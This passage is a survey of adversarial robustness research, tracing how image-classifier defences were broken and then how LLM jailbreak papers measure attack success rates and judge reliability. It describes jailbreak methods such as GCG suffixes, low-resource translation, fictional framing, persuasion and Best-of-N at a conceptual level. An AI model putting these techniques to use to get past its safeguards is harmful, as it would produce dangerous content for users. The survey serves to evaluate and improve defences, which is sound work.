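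Papernot and colleagues found that distillation reduced the success rate of an existing attack on one network from 95% to under 0.5%, and that it shrank the gradients attackers use by a factor of 10^30. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method. That same month, Carlini and Wagner showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that a slightly changed standard attack fooled a distilled network on 96.4% of pictures, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average.

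Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, explains why the older attacks had failed. During training, the network's scores are divided by a temperature of 100, so it learns to produce scores about 100 times larger. After training, the temperature is set to 1 and the scores stay large. If two scores differ by 5, the lower one still gets a probability of almost 1%. If they differ by 500, it gets about 10^−217, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. The small gradients that had seemed to protect the network were a result of this rounding, and dividing the scores by the temperature again was enough to fix the problem for one older attack.

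Carlini and Wagner also designed three new attacks, one for each measure of distance, which succeeded on every picture they tried. They used two standard collections, MNIST (small grey pictures of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures of ten kinds of object). Distillation raised the average L2 change that the attack needed from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, which was far too small an increase to matter.

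Raising the distillation temperature disrupted one older attack but did not make the network harder to fool. In the original evidence, that attack's success rate on MNIST fell from 91% to 24% to 0.5% as the temperature rose from 1 to 5 to 100. Carlini and Wagner saw the same pattern when they repeated the attack. With their own attack, the temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the size of the change needed to fool the network.

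Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation without using its gradients. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a picture made to fool one network also fools another. Carlini and Wagner made pictures that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence, and these also fooled the distilled network. They recommended routinely checking defences against transferred attacks, since any defence that works must stop those too.

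### Ten detectors

Because classifying adversarial examples correctly had proved difficult, many researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six detectors did much worse than their designers had reported, even against an attacker who did not know a detector was present. Against an attacker with full knowledge, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

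A detector by Grosse and colleagues adds a category for adversarial examples to the classifier and trains it on samples of them. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of attacks that Carlini and Wagner had aimed at the unprotected classifier. When they ran the same algorithm against the protected classifier, every attack succeeded, and the average change to the image rose from 2.05 to 2.26. Because only the target of the attack differed, this is probably the clearest demonstration of why a defence needs an adaptive test.

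The most resistant detector used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. It classifies a picture many times and rejects it if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first tried the attack that had worked on other detectors, but this detector still caught 60% of their pictures. If they had stopped there, they would have reported a partial success for the defence. Instead, they found that their attack relied on a function that was hard to optimise, and replaced it with an attack that tried to fool many networks at once, each with different random parts switched off. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it had to change pictures about five times as much as before, though the change was still invisible, and Carlini and Wagner called this the only defence they had not completely broken.

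Results on the MNIST digits were a poor guide to results on other images. Another detector compares a picture's representation inside the network with those of training pictures from its predicted category. On MNIST, evading it took changes large enough for people to begin to notice. It was useless on CIFAR-10, because the detector scored 80% of the adversarial examples as more typical of their category than the original pictures. Grosse's detector could catch 70% of attacks on CIFAR-10 only by also rejecting 40% of ordinary pictures. Carlini and Wagner therefore asked researchers to test on more than MNIST and to report false alarms along with detections. They also asked researchers to release source code, because they could not get it for seven of the ten detectors and had to rebuild them.

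*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested combinations of weak defences, including a set of detectors, and found them hardly more resistant to an adaptive attacker than the individual defences.

### Obfuscated gradients

By 2018, defence papers commonly reported tests against strong multi-step attacks, and some defences seemed to withstand them. That year, the ICLR conference accepted nine papers on defences that supposedly resisted white-box attackers but had no mathematical guarantee. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. A defence obfuscates gradients if its design gives attackers no useful gradient but does not eliminate the inputs that fool the classifier.

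For example, suppose the defender of the linear classifier described earlier adds a step that rounds every input to the nearest 0.01 before the classifier reads it. An input of 0.412 becomes 0.41. If the attacker nudges it to 0.4121, it still becomes 0.41 and the score does not change. The same is true of nearly every tiny nudge to any input, so the computed gradient is zero everywhere. A standard attack then returns the original picture, and a defender who runs only that attack will report that the classifier resists every attempt.

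But the attacker can ignore the rounding when computing the gradient. This gives the same 10,000 directions as before, and the attacker again moves each input by 0.03. An input of 0.412 becomes 0.442, which rounds to 0.44. Since 0.03 is exactly three rounding steps, each rounded value also moves by 0.03, and the score still shifts by 3. The rounding therefore blocks one method of finding the harmful pictures without removing any of them.

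Athalye, Carlini and Wagner turned this idea into a general technique. The attacker runs the complete defence to get the model's output, but replaces the troublesome part with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also found two other causes of obfuscation. Some defences make random choices, so a gradient computed for one choice is unreliable for the next. Attackers can average over many choices to deal with this. Other defences pass the picture through a chain of computations so long that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. Attackers can then rewrite the problem so that the search avoids the chain.

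Xie and colleagues proposed a defence that randomly resized each picture and added a border. They tested it against attacks that used small sets of these random choices, and the strongest left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack over a larger range of choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then built an attack that averaged over the whole range and reduced the accuracy to zero.

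In all they broke six of the seven defences completely. They broke the seventh partly, leaving it with 55% accuracy on MNIST.

They also listed signs of a faulty test. White-box attackers have more access, so if a black-box attack works better, the white-box attack is faulty. For example, pictures made on the unrounded version fool the rounded classifier, while the direct attack fails. A test is also suspect if a single large step works better than many small ones, if random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses, or if a looser limit doesn't help the attacker. An attack with no limit should always succeed, since the attacker can replace the whole picture.

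Readers could sometimes have spotted these symptoms in the original papers. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the rising column of a thermometer. Combined with training on adversarial examples, it kept 80% accuracy in its designers' white-box test but only 67% in their black-box test. A better white-box attack later reduced its accuracy to 30%.

### Thirteen defences

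Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen recent defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, twelve for image classifiers and one for speech recognition. Almost all came with some kind of adaptive test, but Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen.

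The table gives results for six of the defences on CIFAR-10. The limit is the largest change the attacker could make to any pixel value.

| Defence | How it works | Limit | Accuracy under attack, original test | Accuracy under attack, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All | Passes on only the largest signals in each layer | 0.031 | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Matches the joint answer of several networks to a code | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
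| Ensemble diversity | Combines networks trained to differ in their wrong answers | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | Blends the picture with others before classifying it | 0.031 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture | 0.031 | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Uses a separate detector for each category | 0.031 | 55% | 37% |

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break these defences. The original evaluations had usually chosen the wrong attack or run it poorly. For example, the main attacks used to test ensemble diversity took only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut the defence's accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 then cut it to 20%, and 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times from different starting points lowered accuracy to 7%. Adding a different type of attack,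 repeated a few times, reduced it to zero, so stopping at any earlier stage would have made the defence look more robust than it was.

The designers of the error-correcting defence wrote that accuracy dropped to near zero as the limit on the attacker's changes grew, and took this as proof that they had not merely hidden the gradient. But their graph still showed almost 40% accuracy at a limit of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. The code contained two operations that cancelled out mathematically but ruined the gradient numerically. Removing them and using a better-behaved measure of the attack's success brought accuracy below 20%, and a few standard refinements to the attack finished breaking the defence.

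With asymmetrical adversarial training, the designers "seemed to have done everything right", and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defence to hold. The flaw was in the objective of the attack the designers used to test it. One version of the defence accepts a picture if the detector for the predicted category approves it, so an attacker has to fool only that detector. The designers' attack raised the score of whichever wrong category was ahead, even if it was not the predicted one, and so wasted some of the change it was allowed to make to the picture. An attack that targeted one wrong category at a time reduced this version's accuracy from 30% to 11%.

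Some of the thirteen ideas may still have value. ME-Net's training method seemed to make its classifier somewhat more robust. The attack on mixup inference reduced its robustness almost exactly to that of the underlying model, which was already fairly robust. Tramèr and colleagues chose the papers to cover a variety of ideas, so the study can't show what share of all published defences would fail. It does show that acceptance at a leading conference was weak evidence that a defence worked as described, even when the paper included an adaptive test. In twelve of the thirteen cases the designers accepted that the attacks were effective, and in the other they did not reply.

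Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have beaten every defence. That now looks too strong, because a program can do part of this work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) had language models attack defences without human help. In March 2025 one agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of real ones, and a stronger model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real ones.

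### Adversarial training

One method came through these years with its main claim intact. Adversarial training means attacking the model while it is still learning and teaching it the right answers for the pictures that fooled it. In the version that Madry and colleagues described in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), the training procedure looks for the weights θ that solve

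$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

Here x is a training picture, y is its correct label and ℓ is the model's error. The attacker's change is δ, which may not alter any pixel value by more than ε. The maximum inside the brackets is the largest error that an allowed change can cause, which Madry and colleagues approximated with PGD. For each batch of training pictures, the procedure runs the attack against the current model and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered pictures. The attacks therefore keep adapting to the model as it trains.

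Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested this defence along with the others at ICLR 2018. They measured 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031, consistent with its designers' claims, and found no sign of obfuscated gradients. A related method, cascade adversarial training, also performed as its designers had claimed, but they had claimed much less. It kept about 15% accuracy at half the limit.

At 47%, an attacker could still fool the model on more than half of the pictures, whereas an ordinary network of that kind gets about 95% right when nobody attacks it. A model trained against L∞ changes also gains only limited robustness to changes measured in other ways. At the time, researchers had found the method hard to apply to ImageNet, whose pictures are much larger and more varied. The 47% is also an estimate based on the best available attack, while randomised smoothing, which classifies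 many noisy copies of a picture, can prove a limit on how often attacks can succeed.

The protection adversarial training gives also depends on the strength of the attack used during training. Several teams added their own defence to it and got less protection than adversarial training gives alone. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 30% accuracy under attack, and the adversarially trained ME-Net kept 32%, while the same network with adversarial training alone kept over 40%. The added component probably weakened the attack during training, so the model was never trained on the worst inputs. In this case better attacks led directly to a better defence, which supports the view that attack research is necessary groundwork.

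### Guidelines, AutoAttack and RobustBench

In February 2019 Carlini and several others involved, including designers of both attacks and defences, published *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which combined general principles with a checklist drawn from real failures. Many items check whether the attack used to test a defence is itself working properly. Researchers should check that doubling the number of steps doesn't make the attack more successful, which would mean it had stopped too early. They should plot the attack's success rate against the size of the allowed change, increasing the size until the attack always succeeds. They should also include at least one attack that uses no gradients, and try any new attack on a defence that others have already broken. If it fails there as well, the attack is probably at fault.

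The guidelines also call for releasing code and trained models, because rebuilding a defence is slow and may introduce errors. In the ICLR 2018 study, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as testing them.

Carlini and colleagues warned that a useless defence could satisfy every item on their checklist, and that some of the strongest defences, including that of Madry and colleagues, did not. The first item is a warning against following the checklist mindlessly. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), a defence paper whose appendix goes through the checklist, shows both its use and its limits. The appendix reports several attacks, including one designed for the model in question, but its entry under "threat model" mostly lists things the defence does not contain, such as a detector, and doesn't state what the attacker wants or may do.

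*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks that need no tuning, so a defender can't weaken the test by choosing poor settings. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues used it in *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard that came to cover more than 120 models. They report that, in a large study, AutoAttack gave lower robustness figures than the defences' original papers in almost every case.

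A standard attack makes results comparable, but designers can tune new defences to withstand it, much as they could tune them to a fixed test set. Croce and colleagues therefore invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially on models whose scores AutoAttack flags as possibly too high. A good leaderboard score is best read as a minimum requirement for a defence before anyone spends days attacking it by hand.

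*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack, at the usual perturbation limit, alters images so strongly that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them, so it would rarely succeed in practice. The ten detectors of 2017 are a reason to treat this argument with caution, because an attacker who knows about a detector can try to evade it.

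### Whether anyone needs invisible changes

All these studies assumed that the attacker may make only small changes to a given picture. Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that this rule matched no real threat, after looking for a product or service whose attackers would need unnoticeable changes and finding none. Many papers mentioned an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to confuse self-driving cars. Such an attacker could more easily cover the sign or knock it over, and a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway. People who illegally stream a boxing match must keep it watchable, but their viewers don't mind obvious cropping. Spammers design their pictures from scratch, so they aren't limited to small changes to an existing one.

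Gilmer and colleagues also described the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this attack easier because they lower the model's accuracy on unaltered pictures. Gilmer and colleagues then tested the MNIST defence of Madry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its limit of 0.3 per pixel despite many attempts. When they changed only the background around each digit, without regard to the limit, the model's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a random line across the picture also worked, typically after about six tries. Both attacks exceeded the limit, so they did not break the defence, but they show how little its claim covers.

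Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagreed with part of this. He argued that the number of errors matters less to security than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them on other models. Whether a defence is worth a loss of ordinary accuracy then depends on how often attackers appear. For one defended model in the paper, the loss would be worth accepting only if attackers of the expected kind supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs.

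In the 2019 guidelines, which Goodfellow also co-wrote, Carlini and colleagues reply to the main criticism. They agree that small bounded changes are a "highly limited" threat model and that resisting them does not make a system safe. But they consider it almost certain that a model that fails against small changes will also fail against more realistic attacks. The limit also gives researchers a precise problem on which to measure progress.

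The reply is convincing for claims about a model on its own, but less convincing for a complete system, which may have other protections, such as the query detector Blacklight. Passing the first test has also taken much longer than its supporters hoped. *Position* (2025), a critique of later research on attacks and defences, finds that progress has been slow even on this "toy" problem, often because of poor evaluations. It also finds that researchers moved on to problems with language models that are harder to define, solve and evaluate, and that many of them neglected these lessons.

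## Jailbreak papers and the contest for attack success rates

Researchers usually sum up a jailbreak in one number, its attack success rate, even though people can disagree about whether it worked. They have published many of these rates since 2023, and later tests have shown that claims about attacks can fail, as claims about image classifier defences did.

### How jailbreak papers multiplied

People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand. In 2023 Zou and colleagues automated the work with GCG, a method that repeatedly changes a string of text added to a prompt and keeps the changes that make an open model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. Schwinn and colleagues recount that such strings also worked on the largest commercial models, whose internals outsiders cannot see. Some companies soon changed their models so that these strings failed, but outsiders could not tell whether the changes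 had fixed the underlying weakness.

Zou and colleagues also supplied AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests, and a simple scoring rule. A reply counted as a success if it contained none of a set of typical refusal phrases. Later researchers could therefore test improved attacks on the same requests and try to beat the published success rate.

Two groups released benchmarks in 2024 to make attack success rates comparable. HarmBench tested 18 attacks against 32 models and scored them all with one judge model. JailbreakBench tested only four attacks, four models and five defences, but it compared six judges and included a public leaderboard. These figures come from *Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), a review of 272 studies. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) reports that by early 2026 more than 5,700 papers had cited AdvBench, HarmBench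 or the main datasets derived from them. Not all of those papers propose jailbreaks, but the figure gives an idea of how much research relies on a few lists of requests.

Jailbreak papers are easy to produce. New models regularly provide new targets, and access to them is cheap. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) report that they could run a dozen jailbreaks on 313 requests and score the replies in about 15 minutes, for less than a dollar. The attack success rate is also a single percentage, so authors and reviewers can quickly rank a new method against older ones.

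### Rando's objection

Security researcher Javier Rando criticised this trend in *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025). He compared jailbreak research to the years-long competition between teams to classify photographs in the ImageNet dataset most accurately. In his view, jailbreak researchers had started a similar contest for slightly higher success rates, which did little to explain why models fail.

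Rando asks researchers to decide whether they are looking for a new vulnerability or only for a better way to exploit a known one. GCG exposed a new vulnerability by showing that a computed string could defeat a model's training to refuse, and that the same string could work on several models. The first attacks in which one language model wrote jailbreaks for another also exposed something new. But researchers already know that role-play can jailbreak models, so another fictional scenario that succeeds 5% more often teaches them very little. Rando notes that people who test robustness still use the original GCG and ignore its slightly improved successors, though this may also be because a familiar attack makes results easier to compare. Iyer and colleagues provide stronger evidence, having found that few newly reported attacks add anything to their classification.

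Rando's model of a better field is research on buffer overflows. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data into a section of memory than fits there, and an attacker can use the excess to take control of the program. Rando writes that after a famous article explained the technique, researchers didn't publish hundreds of papers on more buffer overflows. The important later attacks exploited the flaw in a fundamentally new way, for instance by reusing code already in the program. Other researchers built defences, such as placing a marker value in memory that reveals tampering, or shuffling memory addresses so that attackers can't predict them.

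The analogy is a fair criticism of repetitive attacks, but it fits defences less well. Engineers knew exactly what goes wrong in a buffer overflow, so they could design protections against it. Nobody can explain as precisely why a model accepts one wording of a harmful request and refuses another, so researchers who stop working on jailbreaks have no equally clear defensive work to turn to.

Rando supports jailbreak papers that break systems whose makers claim they are robust, or that examine new kinds of system, such as models that accept pictures or act as agents. If a company has patched one attack, he sees little value in showing that a small variation gets past the patch, because researchers already know that such patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

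Rando also reports three replies from colleagues. The first is that researchers are poor judges of their own work's importance, so reviewers should help assess it. Rando agrees but thinks an essay like his can still prompt people to reflect. The second is that even incremental papers draw people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely accepts this but would rather newcomers work on problems where they could make more difference. The third is that systems are becoming more robust. Rando agrees, but mostly credits the closed, many-layered systems that companies now run. He argues that these systems protect users but are harder to evaluate, and that people have still broken all of them in some way.

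### What an attack success rate counts

Rando's complaint assumes that the small improvements are real, but often nobody can tell whether they are. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw about which attack is stronger or which system is safer. Some comparisons use rates that measure different things, and others rely on poor measurements.

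The usual definition, in the notation of Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, slightly simplified, is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for some } t \le K\big].$$

Each q_i is one of n goals, the harmful requests that the attacker wants the model to fulfil. The attacker gets up to K tries at each goal, and y_it is the model's reply on try t. The judge, J, returns 1 if it accepts the reply as a success and 0 otherwise. The bold **1** equals 1 for every goal on which the judge accepted at least one reply. Researchers can therefore raise the rate without improving the attack, by choosing easier goals, allowing more tries or using a more lenient judge.

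#### The goals

Many lists of goals are poor tests because they contain similar requests. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests ask for instructions for making a bomb, so a single gap in a model's training can count 24 times. Golchin and Wetter measured similarity between requests and found that, at a strict threshold, over 45% of those in AdvBench were nearly identical to another on the list. HarmBench had fewer duplicates, but at a looser threshold they still made up 16% of its requests, compared with 3.5% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems.

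Other requests can be answered without a jailbreak or can't be fulfilled even with one. One list includes a question about cannabis that GPT-4 readily answered, and another asks for classified information about nuclear weapons, which a model should not have. Schwinn and colleagues add that HarmBench counts reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it, so a low score on those requests may reflect a design choice rather than a successful attack.

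#### The number of tries

If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack that succeeds on 1% of tries. With 90 tries per goal, it reaches a success rate of about 60%. Readers can't compare that figure with the success rate of an attack that got one try.

The number of tries can also change which attack looks better. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna, a small open model. One repeatedly rewrites the request and succeeded on 64% of goals with up to 25 tries. The other wraps the request in a fictional story and succeeded on 32% with one try. When both attacks had up to five tries, the fictional story reached 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. The new limit also cut the rewriting attack's starting points from five to one, which may explain part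 of its fall.

Repeating a harmful request raises the success rate even without an attack. When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain harmful requests once each to Llama 2, an older open model, none succeeded by any of their three scoring methods. They then sent each request 100 times, unchanged. The refusal-phrase rule gave a success rate of 100%, a language model that scored the replies for useful content gave 50%, and an informal check by hand gave about 42%. Llama 2 had given some harmful answers that a single test would have missed, but about half of the apparent successes were not real.

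A judge's mistakes accumulate over repeated tries, just as successes do. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless replies, and these mistakes are independent, an attack that never obtains harmful help will still appear to succeed on 63% of goals after 100 tries at each goal. With 10,000 tries at each goal, it will appear equally successful even if the judge wrongly accepts only one in 10,000 harmless replies.

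### Empty jailbreaks

One group reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, and printed the beginning of a reply that seemed to contain bomb-making instructions. Souly and colleagues began their study by repeating the experiment and reading the replies in full. Most were vacuous or incoherent, and those about explosives contained nothing anyone could act on.

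To see how common the problem was, Souly and colleagues collected replies from four models to 60 requests under 17 jailbreaks. Five people rated each of 1,361 replies. The team took the median rating for each reply and rescaled it to run from 0 (useless) to 1 (fully jailbroken), then scored the same replies with automated judges that other researchers had used.

The table shows how far each judge's average score was above or below the human average. For GPT-3.5 Turbo only, it also shows how closely each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

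| Judge | Average error | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase rule | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| PAIR's judge | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench's judge | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, written instructions | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, specially trained model | −0.02 | 0.90 |

The refusal-phrase rule overstated the harm by almost half the scale. It also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the opposite order from how people ranked them, so a researcher who relied on it would have picked the wrong methods as the strongest.

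StrongREJECT, the judge that Souly and colleagues developed, scores a reply by the formula

$$\text{score} = (1-r)\times\frac{s+c}{2}.$$

Here r is 1 if the model refused and 0 otherwise, while s and c measure how specific and how convincing the reply is. The judge rates both from 1 to 5, and the formula uses those ratings rescaled to between 0 and 1. A reply rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness has s = 0.75 and c = 0.5, so it scores 0.625. A reply that complies but has no useful content scores 0, the same as a refusal.

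Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks that make a model more willing to answer tend to make it less able to answer well, which is one reason for the empty replies. They tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training, so that refusals would not affect the results. The jailbreaks that had most often stopped other models from refusing tended to produce the worst answers from Dolphin. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's score on 171 harmless exam questions.

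The individual papers had exaggerated what their methods could do, but the models were still vulnerable. A few jailbreaks obtained useful answers quite often, particularly those in which a second language model rewrote the request. Taking the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request gave an average score of at least 0.95 on all three models that Souly and colleagues tested. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because picking the best of 37 replies also favours replies that the judge scored too highly.

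### How far to trust a judge model

Most researchers have since replaced the refusal-phrase rule with judge models, some of which are clearly better than others. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 100 requests and replies, about half of them real jailbreaks. The refusal-phrase rule wrongly counted 23% of the failed attacks as jailbreaks, while a BERT classifier missed 74% of the real ones. The experiments that followed used Llama Guard, which had the fewest false alarms, on the principle that it is better to understate an attack's success than overstate it.

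The choice of judge can reverse a ranking of attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 requests from AdvBench and scored the replies in three ways. The classifier in the table is a model trained on human preferences between answers. The language model judge followed StrongREJECT's scoring instructions.

| Attack | Refusal-phrase rule | Classifier | Language model |
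|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Repeated refinement by another model (PAIR) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Computed string of text (GCG) | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Fictional story | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked first among the eight attacks under two of the methods and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's replies to this attack and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. Such a reply neither refuses the request nor helps with it. The classifier gave translation a far higher score than the language model did and the fictional story a far lower one, so the two judges did not differ only in strictness. Nguyen and colleagues did not check the language model's verdicts against independent human labels, so their table shows how much the judges disagree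 but not how often each is right.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), from Schwinn's group, does compare judges with people, and its results are the most discouraging. The researchers attacked four open models using 100 requests from HarmBench, kept only the replies that a StrongREJECT judge had accepted as harmful, and had people rate 6,642 of them. According to the paper's counts, people found only 1,437 of these replies harmful, or 22%. The paper prints 78% beside that number, but it seems to have swapped two percentages, because it also reports that raters gave more harmful ratings less often. The rating standard also favoured the attackers, because a reply counted as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked.

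The researchers then gave four other judges an equal mix of harmful and harmless replies from this collection. The judges' average accuracy was below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining several judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them agreed on the wrong answer.

These replies were unusually hard to judge, because the researchers had kept only those that StrongREJECT accepted and so left out almost all the plain refusals, which are easy. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports better results. StrongREJECT agreed relatively well with people on two datasets, and HarmBench's judge also performed competitively. The two results are compatible, because a judge can be right about most replies and still be wrong about most of those it accepts, on which the success rate entirely depends. This can happen if real successes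 are rare and an attack produces thousands of replies.

This matters most for attacks that rely on many tries, such as Best-of-N, which sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of each request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack, but it came last when the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of accepted replies that people had confirmed. The researchers recommend collecting several accepted replies for each goal before declaring a success.

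### Everything else in the set-up

Hong, Wu and colleagues tested 20 attacks on 11 models and concluded that a success rate describes a whole set-up, including the model, the attack's settings, any defence, the sample of requests and the judge. In one experiment they kept the replies fixed and changed only which version of the request they gave HarmBench's judge. The judge counted between 3% and 18% of the replies as successful when given the original harmful request, and between 83% and 94% when given the attack's disguised version. A reply can fulfil the disguised request without fulfilling the original.

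Some attacks use a second language model as an assistant to write the disguise for a harmful request. Changing only the assistant raised one attack's success rate against the same target from 27% to 61%. The most successful assistant was Vicuna, an old and fairly weak model that never refused, while newer models sometimes declined to write the attack. A paper that doesn't name its assistant therefore omits a factor that can more than double the success rate.

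A low success rate can also result from a model's failure to understand the attack. Ministral-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 55% of plain requests but to only 25% on average after an attack had disguised them. It often failed to understand the disguise. The second figure alone could make the model look safe, although it had answered more than half of the requests without any attack.

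Even general conclusions about which type of attack works best depended on the methods included. On the small open models, attacks that used a language model to search for jailbreaks seemed to lead by 3.9 percentage points, but leaving out a single method put them 2.0 points behind.

### The same trouble in membership inference

Papers on membership inference have a similar problem. In *Position* (ICML 2026), Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr argue that researchers often can't establish whether such an attack has really recognised a model's training data.

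To test a membership inference attack, researchers need texts that they know were in the training data and comparable texts that they know were not. Developers of large models rarely publish their training data, so researchers have collected the second group after the model was trained, and the two groups then differ in other ways. If all the texts in the second group are newer than the model, an "attack" based only on a text's age will tell the groups apart very well without revealing anything about the model. Rando and colleagues warn that comparisons of this kind have led to misleading conclusions.

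It is unclear what counts as membership. A model may know much of the plot of a *Harry Potter* book from reviews and encyclopaedia articles without having been trained on the book itself. With a small classifier, researchers could settle the question by training a second copy without the disputed item and comparing the two, but this is too expensive for a large language model.

### Two diagnoses of the field

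Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr see jailbreaks and membership inference as examples of the field's wider move to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

Attacks, like harm, are hard to define. Research on language models has no equivalent of the limit on pixel changes used in image research, so almost any text may count as an attack. Some inputs plainly shouldn't count, such as a request to repeat a harmful passage the user supplied, but researchers have no agreed rule for excluding them.

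Text consists of separate tokens, with nothing halfway between two words, so an attacker can't follow the gradient in small steps. This makes automated attacks on language models weaker than those on classifiers, and people still find some of the best attacks by hand. It also means defenders can't automatically generate the strongest attacks and train against them, as adversarial training does for images.

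Unreliable judges weaken evaluation, and so does the way people use them. If a defence includes a filter that resembles the judge, the filter will block the replies that the judge would have counted as harmful, and the defence will score almost perfectly while letting through the harmful replies that both miss. Tests of commercial models are also hard to repeat, because companies revise the models without notice.

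Rando and colleagues discuss several opposing views. Some people think the field looks worse only because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. Others think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than misclassified pictures, because a model only has to avoid certain content, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, which makes it hard even to define what the model must never produce. A third group believes enough layers of safeguards will make failures sufficiently rare. Rando and colleagues agree that these layers protect users, but object that complicated and secret systems prevent rigorous testing.

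Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack in typical cases, but say that worst-case robustness has barely improved. Hong, Wu and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers only 4.7% of the time on average across 16 attacks, but 41.8% under the most successful one. Still, the position paper's full title, which includes thephrase "Is Not Making Any Progress", goes further than its argument. A model that resists most attacks is an improvement for its users, even if a determined attacker can still get through.

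The authors suggest that every paper should state whether it aims to expose a real danger or to advance scientific understanding. Demonstrating a serious danger can be valuable even if nobody can measure the harm precisely. They argue that scientific work should concentrate on narrow, precisely defined problems.

Schwinn and colleagues independently reached a similar diagnosis in 2025 and made more detailed proposals. They want some researchers to replace "harmful" with something a simple program can detect, such as whether a model uses a slur after its developers trained it not to. They also propose training a model to reveal a secret key only if it receives a particular hidden input. Researchers would then know that a solution exists, and could measure how well an attack searches for it without needing a judge. Finally, they would like academics to work mainly on open models that don't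 change, and to stop competing to break the newest commercial systems.

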